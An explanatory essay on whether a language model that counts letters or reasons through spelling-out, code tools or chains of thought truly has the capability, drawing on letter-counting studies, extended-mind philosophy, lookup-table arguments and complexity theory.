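# Whether a scaffolded workaround amounts to having a capability

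## The question and the terms needed to state it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces the words that come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built around one. The companies that build them also supply written instructions, notes, tools and programs that manage the network's work, and with that help a system can often do what the network cannot do alone. Some researchers hold that a system has an ability if it reliably gets the result. Others hold that the help makes up for something missing in the network, and that the same weakness will cause failures on other tasks. The disagreement matters for predicting how far such systems will generalise, and it arises even with tasks as simple as counting the letters in a word.

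### Three ways to count the r's in "strawberry"

The word "strawberry" contains three r's, but in 2024 most language models answered "2" when asked to count them, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). The usual explanation is that a language model does not receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into fragments, or tokens, and replaces each with a number. According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), the tokenizer of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, cuts the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". Tokens are a compromise, because predicting whole words would mean choosing among far too many candidates, and predicting single letters would take many more steps for the same text. As a result, the model has only indirect information about spelling, through what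 it learned about each token in training.

The simplest way to get a letter count from a model is to ask for it and accept the answer. Fu and colleagues had eight models count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best but still made a mistake in 17 per cent of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked about one letter per word in 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3 only 34.6 per cent. Those scores may overstate how well models count without intermediate steps, since nothing in the question stopped a model from working through the word before it answered. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, ruled this out by taking only the next token after prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were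 spread evenly over one, two and three, and their small open models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The problem has persisted in products since 2024. Shrivastava, in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words*, reports that in May 2026 Google's search summaries found two p's in "Google", and that the company called counting within words a known challenge.

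Spelling the word out first works much better. In the *Primer*'s recipe, the user asks ChatGPT for the letters in order, then asks how many r's the list contains, and ChatGPT answers three. When Xu and Ma had GPT-4o reason in writing before it answered, its accuracy approached 100 per cent. Correct spelling does not guarantee a correct count, though. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a model writes S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then reports two r's. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT's Voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It spelled the word correctly but kept answering three.

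A model can also write a short program and leave the counting to a computer. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives a Python function that does the counting in one working line. On OpenAI's user forum, in the thread *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, someone had ChatGPT write and run such a program for the invented word "strrawberries" and got the right answer, four. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming solved their counting tasks perfectly when asked for Python but failed when asked the question plainly, even though they had a method that worked.

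Which of these shows that the system can count letters? The answer matters little if we only want the number, but it is important for predicting what the same system will do with a longer word, or without a computer to run its program.

### The model and what surrounds it

Strictly, the *model* is the trained network alone. It is defined by its architecture, the design of its layers and their connections, and by its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed during use. A *forward pass* is one run of the network, through a fixed number of layers, from the input to the next token, or piece of text. If the model gives a count as its very next token, any counting has to happen within the layers of that single pass.

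The *context window* is the text a model can read at one time, including its own earlier output. Spelling out a word helps because the model writes the letters in separate passes and can read them in later ones, which gets round some of the limits of a single pass. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. A user can ask for one, as in the *Primer*'s recipe, but "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1-preview of 2024 produce one without being asked.

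A *tool* is a program outside the model, such as a Python interpreter, that the model can use by writing a request. The *scaffold*, or harness, is everything built around the model that prepares its inputs, stores its notes, runs its tools or selects among its outputs. When the model requests a tool, the scaffold passes on the request, runs the code and puts the result back into the context window. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, draws the boundary at the network's internals, so further training of the weights does not normally count as scaffolding.

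A system that has a scaffold will not necessarily use it well. Landymore reports that after the "seventeen" exchange, an OpenAI employee explained that Voice still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could delegate to more powerful models but had not done so in this case. The system could probably have given a better answer. A claim that a system "can" do something with its tools therefore has to cover whether it will use them.

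A *primitive capability* is an ability the model exercises directly, without assembling it from other abilities or outside aids. A *workaround* combines other abilities or outside aids to reach the result of an ability the model lacks. For a model that fails the direct question, the Python program is clearly a workaround. Spelling out is less clearly one because it needs no outside aid, but it still fits the definition because it builds the count from two other abilities, spelling and tallying. Xu and Ma describe the same result as the model already having what it needs, with written reasoning merely drawing it out. This is a claim of *elicitation*, which means using prompting, scaffolding or light training to get a model to show an ability it already has. Both descriptions fit every score in the experiment, so the scores can't show which is right.

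It is also unsettled whether the direct route fails because of an *architectural gap*, an inability that comes from how the model is built and that more training of the same kind would not remove. If tokens were the whole cause, giving the model separate letters should have fixed the problem, but Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to do this and saw no general improvement. Fu and colleagues found that errors followed the number of repeated letters in a word (correlations of 0.45 to 0.72 across the eight models) much more closely than the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that tokens do matter. It asked for the length of English words, and accuracy without written reasoning fell from 97.7 per cent on words of one token to 46.2 per cent on words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell only from 100 to 75 per cent. Words with more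 tokens tend to be longer, however, so length itself may account for part of the drop. Tokens probably make the task harder without being the only obstacle.

### Four things "equivalent" can mean

People who defend workarounds often say that a system with a reliable procedure is equivalent to one that has the ability outright. Two systems are *functionally equivalent* over a stated range of tasks if they do the same things on those tasks, whatever happens inside them. Whether two systems meet this definition depends heavily on the range chosen, and people sometimes use "equivalent" to mean more than functional equivalence.

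In its weakest sense, "amounts to" means giving the same answers on the tasks somebody has tried. On 28 April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one got the answer one; a reporter using GPT-5.5 got two, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026). 9to5Google reported an unconfirmed suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the "strawberry" answer. If so, the stored reply would match a real counter on that question and no others. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives milder examples from late 2025, when leading models answered the standard question correctly but still made mistakes on slight variations.

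A stronger claim is that the answers agree on *all* tasks of the kind. GPT-4o with written reasoning comes close in Xu and Ma's tests, which also covered substrings, word length and the number of distinct letters. But whether the claim holds depends on which tasks count as the same kind. The models in *CharBench* (2025) did markedly worse at finding a letter's position than at counting it, though the two look like the same sort of task. Training can also produce a narrower skill than its name suggests. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count a given letter, its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6 to 70.4 per cent, but its accuracy on the number of distinct letters fell from 57.8 to 35.0. A person who had learned to count letters would hardly get worse at saying how many different ones there are. No finite set of questions can establish agreement over a whole kind. The Python program has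 an advantage here, because anyone can read its one line and see that it works for "strrawberries" as well as for "strawberry".

A workaround and a direct ability can also differ in the resources they use. Spelling out can match a direct counter on every word and still use more, because it takes many forward passes where a direct answer takes one. The *Primer* put o1-preview's time for the strawberry question at around 22 seconds. A program, however, can use fewer resources than a direct ability. Brooker estimates that a language model good enough to count by itself would use about six orders of magnitude more resources per example than his function does, though he shows no working for the figure. His estimate also covers only running a function that already exists. A system that writes a new program for each question also needs forward passes to write it, call it and read the result. So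 a workaround may use far fewer resources than the ability it stands in for or considerably more, depending largely on how often the system can reuse the program.

The most demanding meaning requires the same answers, produced by the same process. The Python program can satisfy the other three meanings but not this one, because the interpreter goes through the letters and the network does not. The process behind a direct answer is less clear. Datta and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and recovered the correct count from models whose output was wrong. They concluded that the models often compute the correct answer, which late layers then suppress.

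Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found in *Character Information in Language Models* that, in 16 open models, the fragments of a word carried information about its letters even when the sentence contained no question. About 70 per cent of that signal was present before the first layer. A probe that seems to detect a computed result may therefore be detecting stored spelling. For counts, their probes beat simple predictors based on the word alone only after they redesigned the examples to remove shortcuts such as word length. Asking the question added a signal in the late layers, which was stronger in larger models, but they leave open whether it reflects computation. A correct direct answer is thus weak evidence that a model counts as a person does, and anyone who judges a capability by whether the process is the same has to apply that test to direct answers too.

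### Where the dispute began

The argument took its present form in 2024, over general reasoning, a much larger ability than counting letters. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay written for people working on AI safety, defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. The essay contrasted two forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in *Situational Awareness* that further scaling could plausibly produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. François Chollet, who had just launched a $500,000 prize with Mike Knoop for beating the ARC visual puzzles, held that language models were fundamentally incapable of general reasoning and only matched new problems to the vast number they had seen. The essay asked whether this limitation was real, whether larger models would overcome it, and, if they would not, whether scaffolding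 and tools could.

The evidence at the time was mixed. Models did badly at rearranging coloured blocks and failed almost completely when researchers disguised the wording, although the author conceded that some of the disguises would have baffled people too. Models also did badly on the ARC puzzles, but Ryan Greenblatt had got very good ARC results from GPT-4o with a Python interpreter. However, many people had expected AutoGPT and BabyAGI, scaffolds from the year before, to turn language models into effective agents, and both had disappointed. The author gave a 60 per cent chance that the next generation of models, with Python and a simple loop, would solve 85 per cent of the ARC problems, and only a 10 per cent chance that models on their own would do so before these hybrids.

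For a forecast of that sort, whether a system uses the same process as a human researcher matters only indirectly. A scaffolded system that did the full range of a researcher's work at an affordable cost would confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast, however it worked. Chollet's objection applies if the range turns out to be narrower than the tests suggested, and the system's process is one clue to whether it will.

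That exchange is out of date. Its author changed position within months, after a study found o1-preview much better at the blocks problems, including the disguised ones. By late 2026 OpenAI has moved from GPT-4o to GPT-6, and the failures of 2024 don't show what leading systems can do now. Smaller open models remain uneven. Larni and colleagues tested eight, and one with 27 billion parameters gave the length of a string correctly 95.8 per cent of the time, but the best score among the eight for copying out the text between two character positions in a long document was 6.75 per cent.

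## The case that a reliable workaround is the capability

Some people argue that a reliable workaround is a capability because we already credit people with abilities that depend on notebooks and pencils. Others argue that an unfamiliar method can still be general, or that a system's effects on the world depend only on what it gets done and the resources it uses. None of these arguments requires the workaround to work the way a direct ability does.

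### Otto's notebook

Philosophers had a version of this dispute about people long before language models. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers compared two people going to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and then walks there. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

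This rests on what Clark later called the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it went on inside the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrated this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in imagination, but only about 300 to choose the rotation button and have the screen do it. Players press the button to find out whether a shape will fit as well as to place it. Clark and Chalmers thought we would call the rotation mental if a brain implant did it, and the only difference they saw between the implant and the button was that the implant is inside the skull. But a critic can use the same principle to argue that the implant isn't part of the mind, because the button isn't.

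Clark and Chalmers count only some aids as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, trusts that information automatically, and wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. They were unsure about the last condition, since people may pick up beliefs without consciously accepting them. In *Supersizing the Mind*, Clark used the conditions to rule out a book in his home library and web search on a phone, but not the notebook.

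The argument carries over to AI fairly directly. Someone who needs pen and paper for long multiplication can still multiply. If an aid counts because of the job it does, wherever it is located, then a scaffold that does the same job for a model just as dependably should count too. The notebook conditions also rule out some scaffolds. ChatGPT's Voice mode could have passed the "seventeen" question to a stronger model but didn't, so that aid fails the condition of regular use. Notes that a model writes and later rereads are closer to Otto's notebook. An engineer's written instructions differ from the notebook because the model did not put them there, even if they are always present and always followed.

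An obvious objection is that somebody could take Otto's notebook away. Clark and Chalmers answered that Inga can also lose access to her memory, for example when she is asleep or drunk, and that what matters is whether the information is generally there when needed. Another objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe the address itself after looking. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark replied that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it, but we don't because the extra step explains nothing.

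The best-known objection is that being connected to a process is different from being part of it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mocked Clark's view by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They called confusing the two the coupling-constitution fallacy. Aizawa (2010), in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, quotes an example from their earlier work. The kidneys filter the blood with the help of the heart's pumping, but the filtering happens in the kidneys and not throughout the circulatory system.

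Adams and Aizawa wanted a theory of what makes a process cognitive in order to decide what belongs to a mind. They proposed that cognition involves representations whose meaning does not come from social convention, unlike that of written words, and that it follows particular causal patterns, such as the known regularities of human memory. Otto's notebook meets neither requirement. They accepted that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain, and denied only that it does so in ordinary tool use. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they blamed the opposing view on the confusion about coupling and the neglect of what makes a process cognitive.

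In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark (2006) thought the two sides were largely talking past each other. His main reply, which he repeated in *Supersizing the Mind*, applies the riddle to the brain. He asks why a single neuron in a monkey's visual system thought that it saw a spiral. The answer "Because it was coupled to the monkey" is just as absurd, yet the neuron is plainly part of a system that sees, so no part has to think by itself. The coupling matters because it lets the stored information guide what Otto does.

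Clark also rejected both proposed requirements. He imagined Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages and read them later. He argued that we would call this part of their memory, even though the words on the pages get their meaning from convention, and that an alien whose recall lacked the quirks of human memory would still remember things. Aizawa was not persuaded. He pointed out that he and Adams had written about processes as well as objects, and asked whether it was really unintelligible to call the left half of the brain cognitive. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) later defended the extended mind against the same two criticisms.

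For AI systems, the objection works against the claim that a network counts letters when it is connected to a Python interpreter that counts them. But a whole can do things that none of its parts does. In Adams and Aizawa's thermostat example, a metal strip expands and the expansion stays in the strip. Yet the strip and the heater together keep the room warm. So we can accept everything Adams and Aizawa say about coupling and still say that the *system* counts letters.

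A more serious limitation is that Clark and Chalmers were trying to show only that Otto has a belief, not that he can do everything with it that Inga can do with hers. Clark admits that notebook entries do not shift, reorganise and merge as biological memories do. He thinks this doesn't matter because, once Otto has looked something up, it guides his behaviour in the same way. That is true of a street address, but it may not be true for a scientist whose next idea comes from combining two half-remembered results. The argument from human practice gives us good reason to credit a system with the ability to do the tasks it does reliably, but little reason to expect it to succeed at less similar tasks.

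### Competence without a human method

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, borrow a distinction from psychology between performance and competence. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. *Competence* is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it. They observe that researchers readily use this distinction to discount a language model's successes but almost never to excuse its failures. They suspect a bias towards human standards, which takes two forms.

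One mistake, which they call *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that failure on a test always means the competence is missing, when something else may have interfered. Hu and Frank, whose experiment they cite, asked models which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also checked which sentence the models gave the higher probability. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the stated verdicts, because giving a verdict is itself a task. Testing people and models under different conditions can also hide a model's competence. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

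Sometimes the obstacle is inside the network. Nanda and colleagues found that a small network learned a general method for clock-style addition, but memorised answers kept interfering with it until later training removed them. Datta and colleagues reported suppressed letter counts, which may be a similar case.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat its internal processing before answering, without writing anything down. In one test sentence, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. It rated "jars" more likely after a few rounds of processing, and "glow sticks", the correct answer, more likely after further rounds. The network and the question stayed the same, so the early failure did not show that the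 model could not solve the problem.

Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If they are right, giving the models a program that does only the counting should restore their performance. Such a workaround would be useful evidence about their ability to reason by analogy, because it removes one obstacle and leaves the rest of the problem to the model.

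The other form of bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to treat any difference from the human method as a sign that a model's method is not general. A network that learns a procedure for adding any two numbers can add, even if people use a different procedure. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) raise a related concern about research practice in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, arguing that human-derived assumptions, such as that a model must reason in natural language, may hold back the development of language models.

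On this view, a device needs more than the right answers to have a capability. Millière and Rathkopf say that a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. Clark reports that the philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, who judge minds by what their states do, would similarly not call a creature a thinker if it looked up all its actions in a table. By this standard, the one-line Python counter qualifies even though no person counts that way, but a stored reply to the "strawberry" question does not.

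Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the right standard for judging models, because it is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and because models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but say it should use them as a guide to what to look for and leave open whether the same ability can work differently in a model. If the definition of an ability included the physical details of the human brain, no experiment could show that a computer had it.

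I find their notion of "ideal conditions" harder to defend. They compare a model short of computation to a student who fails a sum in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper.

If the student's ideal conditions include pen and paper, the model's could include a Python interpreter, and then every model that writes good code is competent at anything a program can compute. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion is that an obstacle is external to a competence if it arises in parts of the system that play no role when things go well. This works for the grammar verdicts but less well for a chain of thought, because the written steps help produce the success. In theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite, Merrill and Sabharwal found that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single forward pass, and that each written step adds to what they can compute.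 Millière and Rathkopf say that the steps reveal a latent competence, but one could equally say that the steps supply part of it. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a workaround for being strange, but researchers still have to test whether the workaround is general.

### Good enough, and first

The practical argument is about the consequences for science, jobs and safety, not about what counts as competence. Participants in online discussions of AI forecasts have defended it partly on the grounds that people hardly ever reason their way through something wholly new. They argue that people mostly apply concepts they learned from someone else, and that a small child can take weeks to work out which shapes go through which holes in a toy. A system with limited generality could therefore do a very large share of useful work. For the rest, a scaffold could have the model propose new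 ideas and test them against data, or it could ask a person for help.

In one version of the argument, a system that can solve 99 per cent of the problems in a field could make the work nearly 100 times faster. The arithmetic is right under the generous assumptions that all problems take people equally long, the system's own time is negligible and nobody has to check its answers. If the hardest 1 per cent of problems take up 20 per cent of people's working time, the system can make the work at most five times faster. If the problems are equally long but checking each answer takes a tenth of the time people need to solve the problem, the work becomes about nine times faster. Either gain would still be enormous by the standards of most technologies.

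The system also doesn't have to be elegant. Its scaffold might have to retrain the model on solutions found by long, compute-heavy searches, where a better design would learn the same thing with little compute. A clumsy system could still matter a great deal if it were good enough to help develop a better design within a year or two. Defenders of this argument claim only that nobody can currently show that language models won't get that far.

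Sceptics reply that the missing part may be the important part. If innovative science depends on the rare new concept, a system that handles everything else has automated the routine work but not the step that limits progress. Defenders answer that people also make many wrong guesses before finding a good concept. People are better at testing their guesses, but testing may be easy to add to a scaffold. It may well be easy in programming, where a computer can run the code and show whether it works. It looks much harder in fields where a test takes months in a laboratory, or where experts disagree about what would count as success.

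### How reliable is "reliable"?

A workaround usually has more steps than the ability it replaces, and small error rates add up. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent, so that a failure at one step tells us nothing about the others. The chance of getting through without a mistake is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

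0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, or about 37 per cent.

A high success rate on a single step can be useless for a long procedure. If each step independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a procedure of 1,000 steps will succeed about 0.004 per cent of the time. To finish even 100 steps nine times out of ten, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Checking changes this a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds and *c* the share of mistakes that a check catches. Suppose the system gets one new attempt after each mistake it catches, and the check never rejects a correct step. The chance that a step ends up right is then *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. With *p* at 99 per cent, this gives:

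| Share of mistakes caught | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.495% | 60% |
| 90 per cent | 99.891% | 90% |
| All | 99.99% | 99% |

The extra attempts add very little work, since a run of 100 steps needs only about one of them. Most of the added work is in the checks. Their timing also matters. A system that can check only the finished result, and has to start again after a failure, needs an average of 2.7 complete attempts for a task of 100 steps, which may be acceptable, but about 23,000 for a task of 1,000 steps. With a perfect check after every step and one new attempt allowed at each, it would complete the 1,000 steps about 90 per cent of the time.

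These figures all assume that mistakes are independent. In practice they often aren't, which can make the figures too pessimistic. Suppose a system never errs on nine tasks out of ten, and on the tenth gets each step right only 90 per cent of the time. Its average success per step is still 99 per cent, but it completes about 90 per cent of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37 per cent expected if mistakes were independent, because its mistakes are concentrated in the few tasks that fail.

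Dependence between *attempts* is more damaging. Suppose a new attempt fixes half of the mistakes, while the other half recur every time. Even with a perfect check and unlimited attempts, 0.5 per cent of steps will always fail, so the success rate over 100 steps cannot exceed about 61 per cent. The check would still be valuable, because the scaffold could stop and hand the problem to a person instead of delivering a wrong answer.

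A model that checks its own work may repeat the original mistake, as ChatGPT's Voice mode did with "seventeen". Asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer does not help if that answer is wrong. A program that counts the letters is a better check, because it does not share the network's difficulty with spelling.

Architecture matters in practice because an architectural gap would tend to produce the same mistake on every attempt, and retrying cannot remove such a mistake. Someone who cares only about results can ignore how a system works while it is succeeding, but needs to know whether its failures are occasional slips or recurring errors before relying on it for a longer task.

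## The case that brute force signals a missing capability

Critics of workarounds reply that how a system reaches its answers matters even when the answers are right. They look for *brute force*, which means trying or storing very many possibilities instead of exploiting the structure of the problem. If OpenAI did store a reply to the "strawberry" question, that was brute force on a tiny scale, and it failed when somebody asked about "cranberry" instead. The critics expect larger systems to fail in the same way when they meet a task for which they have stored nothing or cannot try enough possibilities.

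### Answers from a table

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we judge a machine by whether a person exchanging typed messages with it can tell it from a human being. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) described a machine that would pass this test with no intelligence. Two people could type only a finite, though enormous, number of English conversations in an hour. Programmers record all those in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with the exchange so far, chooses one at random and types its next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever remark beforehand. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

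Block thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. He also accepted that a programmed machine could have an intelligence of its own if it had general means of learning and solving problems. So he could accept most of what Millière and Rathkopf say about unfamiliar methods. He concluded only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour does not count as intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, attributes the lack of intelligence in Block's machine to its use of language rather than its internal processes.

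The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself estimated that there are around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, assuming 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones. He replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That is fair, but it gives us no reason to suspect that any real system works this way.

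Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) takes the size of the table more seriously. He was answering John Searle, who had imagined a man with no knowledge of Chinese replying to Chinese messages by following instructions in a book. Levesque replaced Chinese with addition, where we can say exactly what the book would contain. One possible book lists every sum of two ten-digit numbers. There are 10¹⁰ such numbers if we allow leading zeros, so the table needs 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries. The other book explains the school method of adding one column at a time and carrying.

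| Digits in each number | Entries in a complete table of sums | Columns to add by the school method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 6 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10 |

Each extra digit makes the lookup table 100 times larger but adds only one column to the school method, which uses the same 100 single-digit sums throughout. Levesque thought 10²⁰ entries was about the most anyone could store in 2009. A table for his main example, adding twenty ten-digit numbers, would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The instructions for adding the same list by columns would fit in a pamphlet. The essay *Artificial Addition* describes an imaginary world where nobody has discovered such a method, and experts build calculators by typing in one arithmetical fact after another.

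Looking things up does not by itself show that a capability is missing. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a child multiplying 771 by 81. She knows by heart that seven eights are 56, and uses that fact inside a procedure that works for numbers of any length. Levesque made the same point with a much bigger table. Suppose someone adds twenty ten-digit numbers by repeatedly using a device that stores all 10²⁰ sums of two such numbers, carrying as needed. Levesque says this person is adding, in an unusual number system with 10¹⁰ digits. But someone who had only memorised the 10²⁰ sums, and looked up each answer in one step, would not know how to add, because that procedure gives no guidance on longer numbers or longer lists. On his view, then, a method counts as addition if it extends easily to cases nobody has stored.

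Levesque ultimately sided with Turing. No table could hold the sums of every list of twenty ten-digit numbers, so anyone who reliably gets them right must be taking the numbers apart and combining the pieces, which is what addition is. Correct behaviour is therefore good evidence of an ability when there are too many possible tasks to store all the answers. This helps the defenders of workarounds as much as the critics, because a system that reliably adds such lists, chosen at random, cannot be reading the sums from memory.

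The evidence is good only if the questions are random. Levesque calculated that a table with 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ sums would almost never contain one chosen at random. But people don't ask questions at random. Millions of users ask about "strawberry" and very few about "strrawberries", so a modest store of answers can cover a large share of what people ask.

### Why growth in cost matters

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that resources bear on what a system is able to do and are not just an engineer's concern. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the size of the problem. Aaronson grants that the difference between 10 and 20 seconds is of no philosophical interest, but thinks some differences are so vast that they become differences in kind, like that between reading a 400-page book and reading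 every possible 400-page book. The theory's main dividing line is between *polynomial* growth, where the time or memory needed for a problem of size *n* rises like *n* or *n*², and *exponential* growth, where it rises like 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Aaronson thinks we already draw this distinction when we say what somebody knows. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, yet no one would say that we know it. He suggests this is because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but no comparably fast method for the second. Similarly, when we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we are asking whether they have a method for answering a large family of questions, and Aaronson would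 add "in a reasonable amount of time".

Another of his examples shows how the number of steps a solver takes can reveal that it has missed the key fact about a problem. You cannot put *n* + 1 pigeons into *n* holes with at most one pigeon in each, and a person sees this by noticing that there are more pigeons than holes. A standard puzzle-solving program, given the problem as a logical formula, starts trying arrangements. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 100 billion ways to assign pigeons to holes. Good programs skip many of them, but researchers have proved that large classes of such programs still need an exponential number of steps.

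Steep growth in computation does not always show a defect in the solver, though. The fastest method Aaronson gives for factoring a large number into primes also becomes impractically slow as the number gets longer, and people are worse at the task than computers. So the amount of computation a system's method needs is informative only in comparison with the best method available.

Aaronson is cautious about drawing conclusions about minds. Some of Searle's critics say that a compact program able to converse would have to contain concepts and ways of learning. They say it would therefore understand in a way that a giant table would not. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but doesn't endorse it. He also asks, without answering, why we should allow pencil and paper but not a computer when we measure what an unaided person can compute.

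An inefficient method can still be general. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* illustrates this with a parable about a world whose technology companies are excited by "Large List Manipulators", which sort a list by inserting one item at a time into its proper place. Sceptics keep naming a length of list that the machines will never sort, and they keep being wrong, because the method works for any length. But the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the length. For a million items, insertion needs something like a trillion steps, while a better method such as quicksort typically needs about 20 million, so the sceptics are right that somebody should look for another method.

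The parable separates two complaints that critics of language models often confuse. Insertion sort is wasteful but general, while a stored table is not general. The author's sceptic could say that language models only memorise, which would make them like the table, but finds it more believable that they memorise too much and learn only a little from the input in front of them.

### Chollet's definition

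Waste can also occur in learning. Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competition based on his puzzles, uses this definition and counts a system as generally intelligent if it learns as efficiently as people do. The definition has four terms besides skill itself:

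- *Scope* is the range of tasks on which we are judging the system.
- *Priors* are what it has before it starts learning, such as knowledge that its designers built in.
- *Experience* is what it then practises on.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the tasks differ from that practice.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea as a ratio, in which the speed of acquiring a skill is divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it:

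intelligence ≈ speed of acquiring new skills ÷ (experience + priors)

The formal version measures these quantities with algorithmic information theory, which defines the amount of information in something as the length of the shortest program that produces it.

A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a system can learn new tasks. As ARC Prize puts it, developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can "buy" whatever level of skill they want. Suppose one player becomes good at a new card game after 20 rounds and another reaches the same standard after 20 million. They are equally good at that game, but only the first is likely to be any good at a different one. Chollet accepts that skill acquired this way is useful and could automate many jobs, provided the jobs stay the same. But he thinks the world changes too much for anyone to prepare a system for everything in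 advance.

Chollet is defining intelligence, not what it means to have a particular ability, and by his account a system can have a skill without being intelligent. His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that a scaffolded system will manage a new task, but it cannot show that the system is unable to do a task it already does reliably.

### Three costs that people confuse

Someone who calls a system brute force may be referring to its *computation per answer*, the *experience needed to learn* the skill, or the *growth with problem size*, which is how steeply the computation rises as tasks get longer or more complicated. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Block's machine would need an astronomical amount of storage but might answer quickly, and a person who has just learned long division from three examples will take several minutes to solve a problem.

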